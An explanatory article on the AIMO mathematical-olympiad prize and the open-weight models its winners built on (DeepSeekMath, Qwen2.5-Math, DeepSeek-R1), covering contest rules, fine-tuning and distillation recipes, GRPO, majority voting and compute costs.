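# The Open-Weight Models Behind the AIMO Winners: DeepSeekMath, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1

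## The AIMO Prize and why entrants start from existing models

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) is a $10 million fund for AI models that can reason mathematically and that anyone can download. XTX Markets, an electronic trading firm, launched it in November 2023. A $5 million grand prize will go to the first publicly shared model that enters an approved competition and performs at the level of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. At the IMO, countries enter teams of six school students, and each student attempts six hard problems over two days. Up to $5 million more is set aside for progress prizes. Three rounds of progress prizes have run on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. AIMO 1 ended in June 2024, AIMO 2 in April 2025 and AIMO 3 in April 2026.

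Most of the money in a round is very hard to win. AIMO 1 had a pool of $1.048 million, but only $253,952 of it was set aside for the top five teams, according to AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*. The rest was for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on two separate problem sets, and would roll over to the next year if no team did. No team has done this, and the AIMO 3 reward for reaching 47, about $1.5 million, also went unclaimed, according to *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* by Nakago (2026), who competed in that round. A team could more reasonably hope for the ordinary first prize, which was $131,072 in AIMO 1, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024), and roughly twice that in each later round.

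### How a round works

Entrants hand in a program and a model, not a list of answers. Kaggle runs the program on its own machines with no internet connection, so the program cannot look anything up or send a problem to a model elsewhere. For each problem it must return a whole number, which in AIMO 3 lay between 0 and 99,999. One set of 50 hidden problems produces the public leaderboard, which teams can watch during the contest. A second set of 50 produces the private leaderboard, which decides the winners. The organisers also publish a few sample problems. One from AIMO 1 concerns the parabola y = kx² − 2kx + l, which meets the line y = 4 at two points a distance of 6 apart, and the task is to find the sum of the squares of the two points' distances from the origin. (The two x-values add up to 2 and differ by 6, so they are 4 and −2, and the answer is 32 + 20 = 52.)

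Whole-number answers can be marked automatically, but in the three Kaggle rounds this meant that a correct number earned full credit even if the reasoning behind it was faulty or missing. The design principles in AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* called instead for solutions that people can read and that an expert panel can grade by olympiad standards.

Entrants describe the working conditions in their own accounts. *CMU-MATH team’s innovative approach secures 2nd place at the AIMO prize* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers AIMO 1, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) covers AIMO 2, and *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) covers AIMO 3. The AMC 12 and AIME in the table are American school competitions used to help select the US olympiad team. The hardware is graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

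| | AIMO 1 | AIMO 2 | AIMO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 April to 27 June 2024 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Late 2025 to 15 April 2026 |
| Difficulty | AMC 12 and AIME, below the IMO | National olympiads | Up to the IMO |
| Hardware | One P100 GPU or two T4 GPUs | Four L4 GPUs | One H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory |
| Time for 50 problems | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Models | Open-weight starting models allowed; no outside model during the run | Same, including models released mid-contest | Same; Kaggle also scored models released mid-contest |

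The last row matters because open models improved quickly while the contests were running. DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, while AIMO 2 was under way, and the eventual winners still had time to train on R1's solutions. In AIMO 3, Nitarach got a leaderboard score for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in 2026.

Five hours for 50 problems allows an average of six minutes each. Moshkov and colleagues budgeted 350 seconds per problem and let the program carry unused time over to later ones, up to a ceiling of 560 seconds. Problems came one at a time, so the program could not save time for harder ones it had not yet seen. Memory was the other constraint. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually take two bytes each, so a model with 7 billion of them fills 14 GB, nearly all the memory of a P100. On the H100 of AIMO 3, Nitarach ran OpenAI's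 gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format that took about 75 GB, which left about 5 GB for the working memory of eight simultaneous attempts. An entrant must therefore first decide which model to fit on the machine.

### What the openness rule asks of a borrowed model

According to AIMO Prize, teams had to accept "the open publication of the teams' code, methodology, data, and model parameters" to be eligible for a prize in AIMO 1. The fund's more loosely worded general terms require winners to have followed a "public sharing protocol" by the time they receive the money.

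Applying this to a model that somebody else built takes some interpretation. Language models begin with pretraining, in which a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result, before any tuning for a particular task, is called a base model. Most AIMO teams then fine-tuned a model, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the existing parameters and does not usually add a separate part, so a team that publishes its fine-tuned model also republishes nearly everything in the original. It can do that only if it has the original parameters and a licence to pass them on.

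A team can publish the examples it used for fine-tuning, but not the pretraining documents, because the original developer never shared them. The phrase "the teams' … data" seems to leave those documents out, and the organisers applied it that way in AIMO 1. They awarded second place and $65,536 to Wu and colleagues, who had fine-tuned two models from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and released their own code and datasets. DeepSeek had released the model's parameters but not its training corpus.

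An open-weight model is one whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes a fully open release by the American institute Ai2, which includes the data, the code, the logs and snapshots of the model at intermediate stages. Most models that people call open are only open-weight, and Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. The Kaggle rounds accepted open-weight starting models, but in June 2026 the organisers announced a separate proof-writing contest limited to three fully open families: OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus (AIMO Prize, 2026).

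### Why not a closed model, or a new one?

The strongest models at the time of each round were mostly closed, meaning their developers sold access over the internet and kept the parameters private. A team could not use such a model under AIMO's rules, because its program could not reach the model during the run and the team could not publish the model's parameters afterwards.

Closed models could still help before the contest, as teachers. Wu and colleagues collected 2,600 problems with whole-number answers and prompted GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, along with the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2, to write 64 solutions to each. They threw away every solution that ended in a wrong answer, kept 41,160, and trained their own model on those. This is distillation: training a model, usually a smaller one, on solutions written by a stronger one. The teacher and the starting model need not be related,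 or equally open. *FM-Pochi-32B*, a proof-writing model from 2026, is a good illustration. Its makers started from the fully open OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Their teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next piece of text, which carries more information than finished solutions do. (OLMo 3.1 32B Think had already had training in reasoning, so "starting model" fits it better than "base model".)

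A rough calculation suggests that a team could not pretrain its own model for the prize money. Qwen2.5-14B, the base model behind the AIMO 2 winner, has 14.7 billion parameters, and Alibaba reported using up to 18 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) to pretrain the Qwen2.5 family. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 1.1 million hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. That is more than eight times the first prize, and more than the $1.5 million for reaching 47, before counting staff, data or failed runs.

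Entrants can afford to fine-tune a model, though it can be expensive. Wu and colleagues spent about $1,000 generating solutions. They estimated that the AIMO 1 winner had spent more than $100,000 on the same step, which would be most of its first prize.

### Code and repeated attempts

Besides the choice of model, two techniques recur in all three rounds. One is tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), in which a model alternates between written reasoning and short Python programs. The contest software runs each program and returns the output to the model, which then continues. Programs help because language models often make mistakes in long calculations. A program can also try thousands of cases, too many to work through in writing. If it crashes, the model can read the error message and try again. In AIMO 2, Moshkov and colleagues allowed at most six programs per attempt, limited each to two seconds,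 and returned only the first 200 characters of output to the model.

The other technique is majority voting. A model picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can try the same problem many times in different ways. The program collects the final answers and submits the most common one.

If a model makes three independent attempts at a problem, each right with probability p, the chance that at least two are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, slightly better than a single attempt. At p = 0.3 it is 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216, which is worse than the 0.3 of a single attempt. So majority voting helps a strong model but can hurt a weak one. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows that, as the number of attempts grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half. By the same arithmetic, it approaches 0 if p is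 below one half.

This calculation is too pessimistic about weak models because it treats all wrong answers as if they were the same. In a contest with 100,000 possible answers, mistakes often scatter, so the right answer can be the most common one without having a majority. If p is again 0.3 but no two wrong attempts ever agree, the vote is a three-way tie when exactly one of three attempts is right, which happens with probability 0.441. A random pick then finds the right answer a third of the time. That adds 0.147 to the 0.216, for a total of 0.363, compared with 0.3 for a single attempt.

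Results from Moshkov and colleagues show that the right answer can win the vote with less than half of the attempts. They tested a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. On average 26.8% of attempts were right, but voting gave the right answer on 18 of the problems (60%). If at least half of the attempts had been right on each of those 18, the average would have been at least 30%, so the right answer must have won with less than half on at least one problem.

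Wrong answers don't always scatter, however, because a model can misread a problem the same way every time, and extra attempts then only repeat the mistake. Nitarach gives a formula for this loss, in which N attempts whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 therefore count for only 2.6. Nitarach also estimated the correlation from AIMO 3 runs, found it negative in all 19 cases, and concluded that the models' wrong answers scatter. The estimates are weak evidence for this, because the estimator takes the success rate from the same N attempts. It then equals −1/(N − 1) for any mixture of right and wrong answers, whether or not the wrong ones scatter.

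When a wrong answer gets the most votes, some attempts may still have reached the right one. Pass@k measures the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. With 32 attempts at each of the ten sample problems from AIMO 1, Wu and colleagues' model solved two by majority vote. On two more, it found the right answer but wrong answers outvoted it, so its pass@32 was four out of ten. Wu and colleagues then trained a second model to score each solution and weighted the votes by those scores, which raised the number of problems solved to four.

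## DeepSeekMath and the 2024 winner, NuminaMath-7B-TIR

The top two teams in AIMO 1 both started from DeepSeekMath, a family of three 7-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek released in February 2024. The models narrowly qualified, since AIMO 1 admitted only those released before 23 February. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model, DeepSeekMath-Base, on worked solutions to make DeepSeekMath-Instruct, then used reinforcement learning to turn that into DeepSeekMath-RL. Wu and colleagues, who finished second, started from DeepSeekMath-RL. The winning team, Numina, started from DeepSeekMath-Base and did all the later training themselves.

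### How DeepSeek made the base model

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, report that they also started from an existing model, DeepSeek's programming model DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 7B, because a code model seemed a better starting point than a general one. They tested this on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. After training on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics, it solved 15.3% of MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. With general text in place of the code, it solved 14.4%. When the model had to answer by writing Python, it scored 9.4% with the code training and 6.7% with the general text. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the 0.9-point gap could easily be chance, but the 2.7-point gap probably isn't.

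The mathematical text came mostly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. After removing duplicates, Shao and colleagues had 40 billion pages, and fewer than one in a thousand ended up in their final collection. To find them, they trained fastText, a small and fast text classifier, on 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection called OpenWebMath and 500,000 random pages from Common Crawl. They ranked the pages by the classifier's scores and kept the top 40 billion tokens.

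The classifier's first pass missed a lot of mathematics because its training examples were not varied enough. To find more, the team counted a website as mathematical if the classifier had picked out more than 10% of its pages, and people then marked which parts of the site held the mathematics (on mathoverflow.net, for instance, the addresses under mathoverflow.net/questions). The team added the pages that the classifier had missed in those parts to its examples and trained it again. They stopped after the fourth round, when nearly 98% of the data had already been collected in the third. The final collection had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens, about nine times as much as OpenWebMath. To keep test questions out, the team deleted any text that shared an exact run of ten words with a benchmark such as MATH, though this filter does not catch paraphrases.

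They then trained the code model on another 500 billion tokens. The new collection supplied 56% of these, GitHub code 20%, general web text 10%, arXiv research papers 10%, and a set of mathematical code 4%. The collection contained 120 billion tokens but supplied 280 billion, so they used each page more than twice on average. The arXiv papers may not have helped. In separate tests, training on them alone brought no notable improvement on any benchmark, although Shao and colleagues did not test them as part of a mixture.

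The extra training raised the MATH score from 12.5% to 36.2%. The best open base model, Llemma, had scored 25.3% with 34 billion parameters, and Minerva, a closed Google model with 540 billion, had scored 33.6%. Minerva was still ahead on university course problems, by 17.6% to 15.4%, but it was too large to run on Kaggle's machines, which could run a 7-billion-parameter model.

### GRPO

The same paper introduced a reinforcement learning method that many later reasoning models used, including DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. What matters is how much better an attempt did than expected, which researchers call its advantage. The usual method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets the expectation from a second model, typically about as large as the one in training,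 and this takes a lot of memory. Shao and colleagues dropped that second model. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the others. For an answer with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. To keep the model from changing too fast, training caps how much shifting a token's probability can improve the objective in one update, and it penalizes drift from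 a reference copy of the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of 64 answers is correct, its advantage is √63, or about 7.9. If 63 of the 64 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only about 0.13. When all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Rewards of exactly 1 and 0 are a simplification, because Shao and colleagues trained a separate reward model to score the answers. They still needed that model, but not the one PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. They ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each, and the MATH score rose from 46.8% for DeepSeekMath-Instruct to 51.7% for DeepSeekMath-RL.

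Majority voting improved as well, but pass@k did not. The model became more likely to give correct answers it could already reach some of the time, but no better at reaching new ones. Shao and colleagues suspected that their narrow set of questions and simple sampling method were part of the reason. The better voting is still useful to an AIMO entrant, because the vote decides which answer is submitted. DeepSeek has since extended the DeepSeekMath line to proofs. The model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) outperformed GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing them in all five areas of olympiad mathematics that DeepSeek compared.

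### Numina's two rounds of fine-tuning

The AIMO 1 winner used none of this reinforcement learning. Numina's model card lists DeepSeekMath-Base as the starting model, and all later training was supervised, meaning the model learned to reproduce finished solutions.

The AIMO Prize inspired a group of AI and mathematics enthusiasts to found Numina in late 2023. Two fine-tuning specialists from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, joined early in 2024. The team's account, *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* (Hugging Face, 2024), describes a two-stage recipe they took largely from an earlier paper, *MuMath-Code*.

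In stage 1 the team fine-tuned the base model on problems with step-by-step written solutions. The problems ranged from Chinese high-school exercises to international olympiad problems, and most came from PDFs of exam papers and from online mathematics forums. The team extracted the text, split it into problems and solutions, translated it into English and rewrote the solutions in a uniform step-by-step style. The set that Numina later published has more than 860,000 problems.

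Stage 2 taught the model to use Python. The team picked problems with numerical answers, mostly whole numbers, and had the closed model GPT-4 write TIR solutions to them. They discarded solutions with wrong final answers and ran this process three times. Hugging Face puts the number of problems at about 60,000, while the published set has more than 70,000.

Training took 10 hours on eight H100s, which comes to $160 at $2 per GPU-hour. Wu and colleagues thought GPT-4's solutions had cost $100,000 or more. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Qwen2.5, training on DeepSeek's 500 billion tokens would have taken about 15,000 H100-hours, or roughly $30,000. If both estimates are about right, Numina's data cost more than the training run that turned DeepSeek's code model into a mathematical one. However, the $30,000 excludes staff, failed runs, the search through Common Crawl, and the pretraining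 of the code model.

### SC-TIR, step by step

On Kaggle, Numina's program combined majority voting, also known as self-consistency, with TIR, and the team called the result SC-TIR. For each problem it did the following:

1. Copy the problem 48 times to start 48 separate attempts.
2. Let the model write each attempt until it completes a block of Python code.
3. Run the code and add the output to the attempt, including the error message if the code crashed.
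4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to four rounds in all, and drop any attempt that breaks down, for example one with unfinished code.
5. Collect the final answers from the attempts that are left and submit the most common one.

The team had first used a public notebook by another entrant, Abdur Rafae, but its scores varied too much from run to run. Problems came in random order, and methods that stop early on some problems had less time for the rest when the hard ones came first. Scores with SC-TIR varied much less. Using more than 48 attempts or more than four rounds did not help.

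The weights also had to run on Kaggle's old T4 GPUs, which do not support bfloat16, the 16-bit number format of the released model. Converting the weights to the older float16 format made the model worse, and 32-bit weights did not fit in memory. Numina therefore compressed the weights to 8 bits (one byte) each, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to about 7 GB but slightly reduced its accuracy.

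The team chose between models using four validation sets of their own, two from the AMC 12 and AIME and two from MATH. The public leaderboard had only 50 problems and allowed two submissions a day, so relying on it could easily have led them to tune the program to those particular problems. AI-MO's *AIMO Progress Prize* (2024), the team's collection of downloads, contains all four validation sets, the model and a compressed version of the model.

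Numina placed first among 1,161 teams, solving 29 of the 50 private problems. Wu and colleagues came second with 22. They noted that proficient human competitors could easily solve more than 95% of such problems.

### The other prize winners

Wu and colleagues trained both their solver and their scoring model from DeepSeekMath-RL. The scoring model needed examples of both right and wrong solutions, but the solver got nearly all of its own training problems right, so it produced too few wrong ones. For the MATH problems, they mixed the parameters of DeepSeekMath-RL and DeepSeekMath-Base in eight proportions, from 30% to 100% RL. This gave them eight models of varying skill with very little computation, and they sampled two solutions per problem from each. They could do this only because DeepSeek had released the weights of both models.

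Only the top two teams' starting models are established. PR Newswire's announcement of the result mentions only Numina, and neither of the top two teams discusses the models used by the teams in third to fifth place. DeepSeekMath is a reasonable guess for those three, since Hugging Face mentions that the public Kaggle notebooks were running DeepSeekMath-RL.

### How much came from DeepSeek

Yann Fleureau, a co-founder of Numina, called the team's dataset "a key success factor" in PR Newswire's announcement. Hugging Face's account also gives a lot of credit to the starting model. Applying the same recipe to other models would help separate the two effects, and Numina did try InternLM-20B, CodeLlama-33B and Mixtral-8x7B. The team dropped all three, partly because DeepSeek's mathematical pretraining made its 7B model "very hard to beat" and partly because larger models ran slowly and timed out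 on the T4 GPUs. Without scores, it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

MATH scores from Shao and colleagues and Hugging Face give a rough idea of what each stage of training added.

| Model | Training added | MATH, text only | MATH, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 7B | (DeepSeek's starting point) | 12.5% | – |
| DeepSeekMath-Base | 500 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and code | 36.2% | 31.4% |
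| DeepSeekMath-Instruct | DeepSeek's 776,000 worked solutions | 46.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-RL | GRPO | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | Numina's stage 1, from DeepSeekMath-Base | 56.3% | – |
| NuminaMath-7B-TIR | Numina's stage 2 | – | 68.2% |

The base models had worked examples in their prompts and the later models did not, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The most useful comparison is between NuminaMath-7B-TIR and DeepSeekMath-RL with Python, which share a base model. NuminaMath-7B-TIR scores 9.4 points higher. That lead is partly due to DeepSeek's work, because the Numina team modelled their dataset on the one Shao and colleagues described for DeepSeekMath-Instruct.

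Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference on the contest problems. Numina's early entries, which had only stage 1 training, solved at most 8 of the 50 public problems. Training on an existing set of solutions that each used a single Python program raised this to 16. The final model scored 29 on the public set too, according to Numina's model card. It also had 48 attempts per problem, up from 32 for the early entries, but the team credited most of the improvement to the new data.

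Wu and colleagues' tests suggest the opposite, but they started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained to use Python. On a selection of MATH problems, DeepSeekMath-RL solved 60.7% with one attempt per problem when it could run code and correct its mistakes. Voting over 64 attempts raised this to 72.5%, and the team's own fine-tuning raised it to 76.5%. Fine-tuning added 4 points, about a third of what voting added. Numina also tried more reinforcement learning on DeepSeekMath-RL and saw no significant gain. A simpler method, which trains a model on its own right and wrong attempts, worked slightly better, but the team ran out of time to apply it to the final model.

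NuminaMath-7B-TIR struggles with geometry, a weakness that may have come from its base model, DeepSeekMath. Shao and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses, and suspected a bias in how they had selected the training data. Numina blamed its model's small size and inability to see diagrams. If the cause was DeepSeek's data, fine-tuning on more than 860,000 problems did not make up for it.

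## Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 2025 winners

When AIMO 2 opened in October 2024, DeepSeekMath was no longer the best small model to start from. A month earlier, Alibaba had released two model families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math. It pretrained Qwen2.5 on text of all kinds, and made Qwen2.5-Math by training three of the Qwen2.5 base models (1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters) further on mathematics. The top two teams in AIMO 2 both used models with about 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math has no model of that size, so both entries derive from the general Qwen2.5-14B. NVIDIA's winning team started from it directly, while the runner-up, imagination-research, started from a version that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning.

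### How Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method much like DeepSeek's, but with far more model-written text. Alibaba collected mathematical web pages, used a small Qwen2 model to rate their quality, and had a large one write new questions and answers with the pages as reference material. It trained its earlier Qwen2-Math models on the resulting 700 billion tokens. The largest of these models then wrote more training text, which, together with additional web pages, books and code, brought the collection to over 1 trillion tokens, about eight times the size of DeepSeek's. The 7B Qwen2.5-Math base model, trained on this larger collection, scored 55.4% on MATH, compared with 36.2% for DeepSeekMath-Base.

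Alibaba also released tuned versions, called Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The team first fine-tuned the base models on worked solutions, some in plain text and some with Python. The problems included Numina's published set, so data from the AIMO 1 winner helped to train these models. They then ran GRPO on 66,000 problems for which between two and five of eight sampled answers were right, leaving out problems that were too hard or too easy to learn much from. The reward for each answer combined a check of the final answer, r_v, which is 1 or 0, with a score r_m from a separate reward model:

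r = σ(0.5 r_m) + (r_v − 1)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A right answer therefore earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. The reward model can rank the right answers, but it can never raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's. The tuned 7B model solved about 85% of MATH with Python, compared with 68.2% for NuminaMath-7B-TIR.

Qwen2.5-Math can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, which is a serious limitation for AIMO. That is enough for an ordinary written solution, but the reasoning models of 2025 write much more. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025), which came out of another AIMO 2 entry, tested small reasoning models and found that they used roughly 10,000 tokens on an average AIME problem.

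### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek's work on long reasoning began with *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general base model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The researchers rewarded the model for correct final answers and for marking off its reasoning from its answer. They avoided reward models because a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

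DeepSeek called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. As training went on, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches when one failed. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, the team trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages, with these AIME 2024 scores after each:

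1. Fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand R1-Zero solutions, rewritten in a readable, conversational style (59.0%).
2. Apply reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language (74.0%).
3. Have that model write many new solutions, keep the correct and readable ones, and fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on them together with general writing and question answering (78.1%).
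4. Apply reinforcement learning once more, now also rewarding helpful and harmless answers (79.8%).

R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, so the four stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. They also produced solutions that smaller models could learn from. Guo and colleagues put the total cost of R1-Zero, the data and R1 at $294,000, excluding the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

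### The R1 distillations

The stage 3 data contained 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, 20,519 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general topics. An intermediate version of R1 generated the reasoning samples. DeepSeek used the full set to fine-tune four Qwen models and two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. It trained each model for two or three passes over the data, without reinforcement learning.

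The table gives the average share of AIME 2024 problems solved in a single attempt. NVIDIA's figures come from Moshkov and colleagues, who retested the Qwen versions.

| R1 distillation | Starting model | DeepSeek's test | NVIDIA's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 66.9% |
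| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | – |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | – |

*A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* also measured the three smallest Qwen versions, at 27.8%, 51.0% and 63.3%. All seven repeat measurements are below DeepSeek's, so it is safer to compare models tested by the same laboratory. Still, in every measurement the small models did far better than GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% in DeepSeek's test. The starting model also seems to matter, since the 32B Qwen version did slightly better than a Llama version more than twice its size.

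DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much from reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 steps of this training, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. For an AIMO team with a few months and limited computing power, training on R1's solutions was clearly the better option.

### How NVIDIA built its dataset

The winning team, NemoSkills, trained its own models from Qwen2.5-14B-Base instead of using DeepSeek's distilled models, and used a much larger set of mathematical solutions. The problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people discuss competition mathematics. Moshkov and colleagues started with 620,000 discussions and left out the middle-school forum because its problems were too easy.

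Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model tuned to follow instructions, did most of the preparation. It extracted the problems, removed multiple-choice, yes-or-no and invalid ones, and looked for final answers in the forum replies. It also turned proof problems into questions with definite answers that a program could check. After the team removed questions that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks, 540,000 problems remained: 260,000 converted proofs, 190,000 with an answer from the forum, and 90,000 with no answer.

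DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem. The team discarded solutions that did not reach the expected answer and kept 3.2 million of the 5.2 million. Of those kept, 2.7 million came from R1. For the converted proofs and the problems without a forum answer, the team treated the most common answer among the solutions as correct. These make up about 65% of the problems, so if the models tended to make the same mistake on one of them, that mistake went into the training data.

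The problem counts in NVIDIA's publications do not match. *OpenMathReasoning*, the dataset's release page, lists 306,000 problems with solutions and 193,000 without, or 499,000 in all. The 540,000 is the number of problems after preparation, before any model tried to solve them, and the 306,000 is probably the number with at least one solution that survived the filtering. NVIDIA does not explain why the release has about 41,000 fewer problems than the prepared set. The 3.2 million solutions average about ten for each solved problem.

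### Teaching a reasoning model to use Python

R1 and QwQ-32B did not produce TIR solutions, even when given explicit instructions and examples. Moshkov and colleagues suspected that heavy training on reasoning had made it hard for these models to depart from their usual format. The team got better results from LIMO-Qwen-32B, an instruction-following model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a small number of reasoning examples. It used Python on about half the problems, and the team collected 1.2 million of its solutions.

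Most of the 1.2 million solutions were not very useful. The model often ran code just to check a calculation it had already done, while the team wanted programs that replaced a lot of reasoning, for example by searching through every possible case. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct label each block of code by whether it produced a new result or only checked an old one, and by whether its contribution was significant, moderate or trivial. They kept a solution if it had at least one new and significant block, or if more than half its blocks were new and moderate. They also removed wrong answers, solutions without code, and solutions with more than two code blocks, which left 15,000 solutions.

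They fine-tuned QwQ-32B on these 15,000 and used it to generate 700,000 more, of which they kept 260,000. They then trained an intermediate version of their 14B model on those and used it to generate the final set of 1.7 million. In these later rounds, filtering by the labels did more harm than good, so the team filtered only for correct answers and the use of code.

### GenSelect

The team developed GenSelect to recover right answers that majority voting loses. In GenSelect, a model reads summaries of several solutions and picks the most promising. To create training data, the team grouped 2 to 16 summaries at a time, including at least one right and one wrong solution, and asked QwQ-32B to choose one. They kept the 566,000 cases in which it chose a correct solution, and trained their models to write a short comparison followed by a choice. Models trained on the full reasoning would have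 been only 1 to 2% more accurate but much slower to run.

In tests with 64 attempts per problem, the team repeatedly drew 16 of them, had the model choose one each time, and took a vote over the choices. The 14B model with Python scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 with or without this step. On 196 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the step raised its score from 70.9% to 72.4%, or about three more problems.

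### What ran on Kaggle

The contest entry used only part of this work. Moshkov and colleagues report that they trained the contest model on 2.2 million text solutions from R1, without the converted proofs, and then briefly on the 15,000 TIR solutions from LIMO-Qwen-32B. They used no solutions from QwQ-32B, and they left out GenSelect because it took too long for the contest's time limit. *Math Test?*, NVIDIA's announcement of the win, names R1 and QwQ-32B as the main sources of the solutions, which is true of the final dataset but not of the contest model's training data.

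The TIR training made the model more accurate but its solutions longer. The team solved the length problem by merging the models from before and after that training. Each parameter in the merged model is a weighted average, with 30% from the earlier model and 70% from the later one. The team tested the earlier, later and merged models on 256 recent AIME and HMMT problems, with a vote over 16 attempts.

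| Model | Accuracy with voting | Average tokens per solution | Average code runs per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text solutions only | 62.9% | 11,203 | – |
| After TIR training | 66.8% | 15,834 | 2.73 |
| Merged | 69.1% | 12,489 | 0.85 |

Speed also mattered. The original 16-bit model produced 210 tokens a second on four L4 GPUs. Compressing it to 8 bits raised this to 310, and speculative decoding raised it to 554. In this technique, a small network predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time. If these speeds are totals across all simultaneous attempts, 350 seconds was enough for 15 or 16 solutions of average length, instead of about 6. Compressing the model to 4 bits also made it fast, but cut its AIME 2024 score from 82.7% to 72.7%. The program saved more time by stopping early. For instance, it could cancel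 the rest of a batch of 16 attempts once the first four or five to finish had the same answer.

The entry solved 34 of the 50 private problems. The team had a better model by the end of the contest, but never got a high leaderboard score with it. The new model generated about 10% more tokens per solution, which left less time for hard problems. The team could submit only once a day and scores varied a lot between runs, so it did not work this out in time.

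### What the extra data bought

NVIDIA's final models can be compared with DeepSeek's distillations of the same size, which were built from the same Qwen base models. For its 1.5B and 7B versions, NVIDIA had to extend Qwen2.5-Math's 4,096-token limit by changing how the model encodes each token's position. The scores below all come from NVIDIA's tests on AIME 2024 and are for single attempts without Python.

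| Size | DeepSeek's distillation | NVIDIA's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.8% | 61.6% | 34.8 points |
| 7B | 54.4% | 74.8% | 20.4 points |
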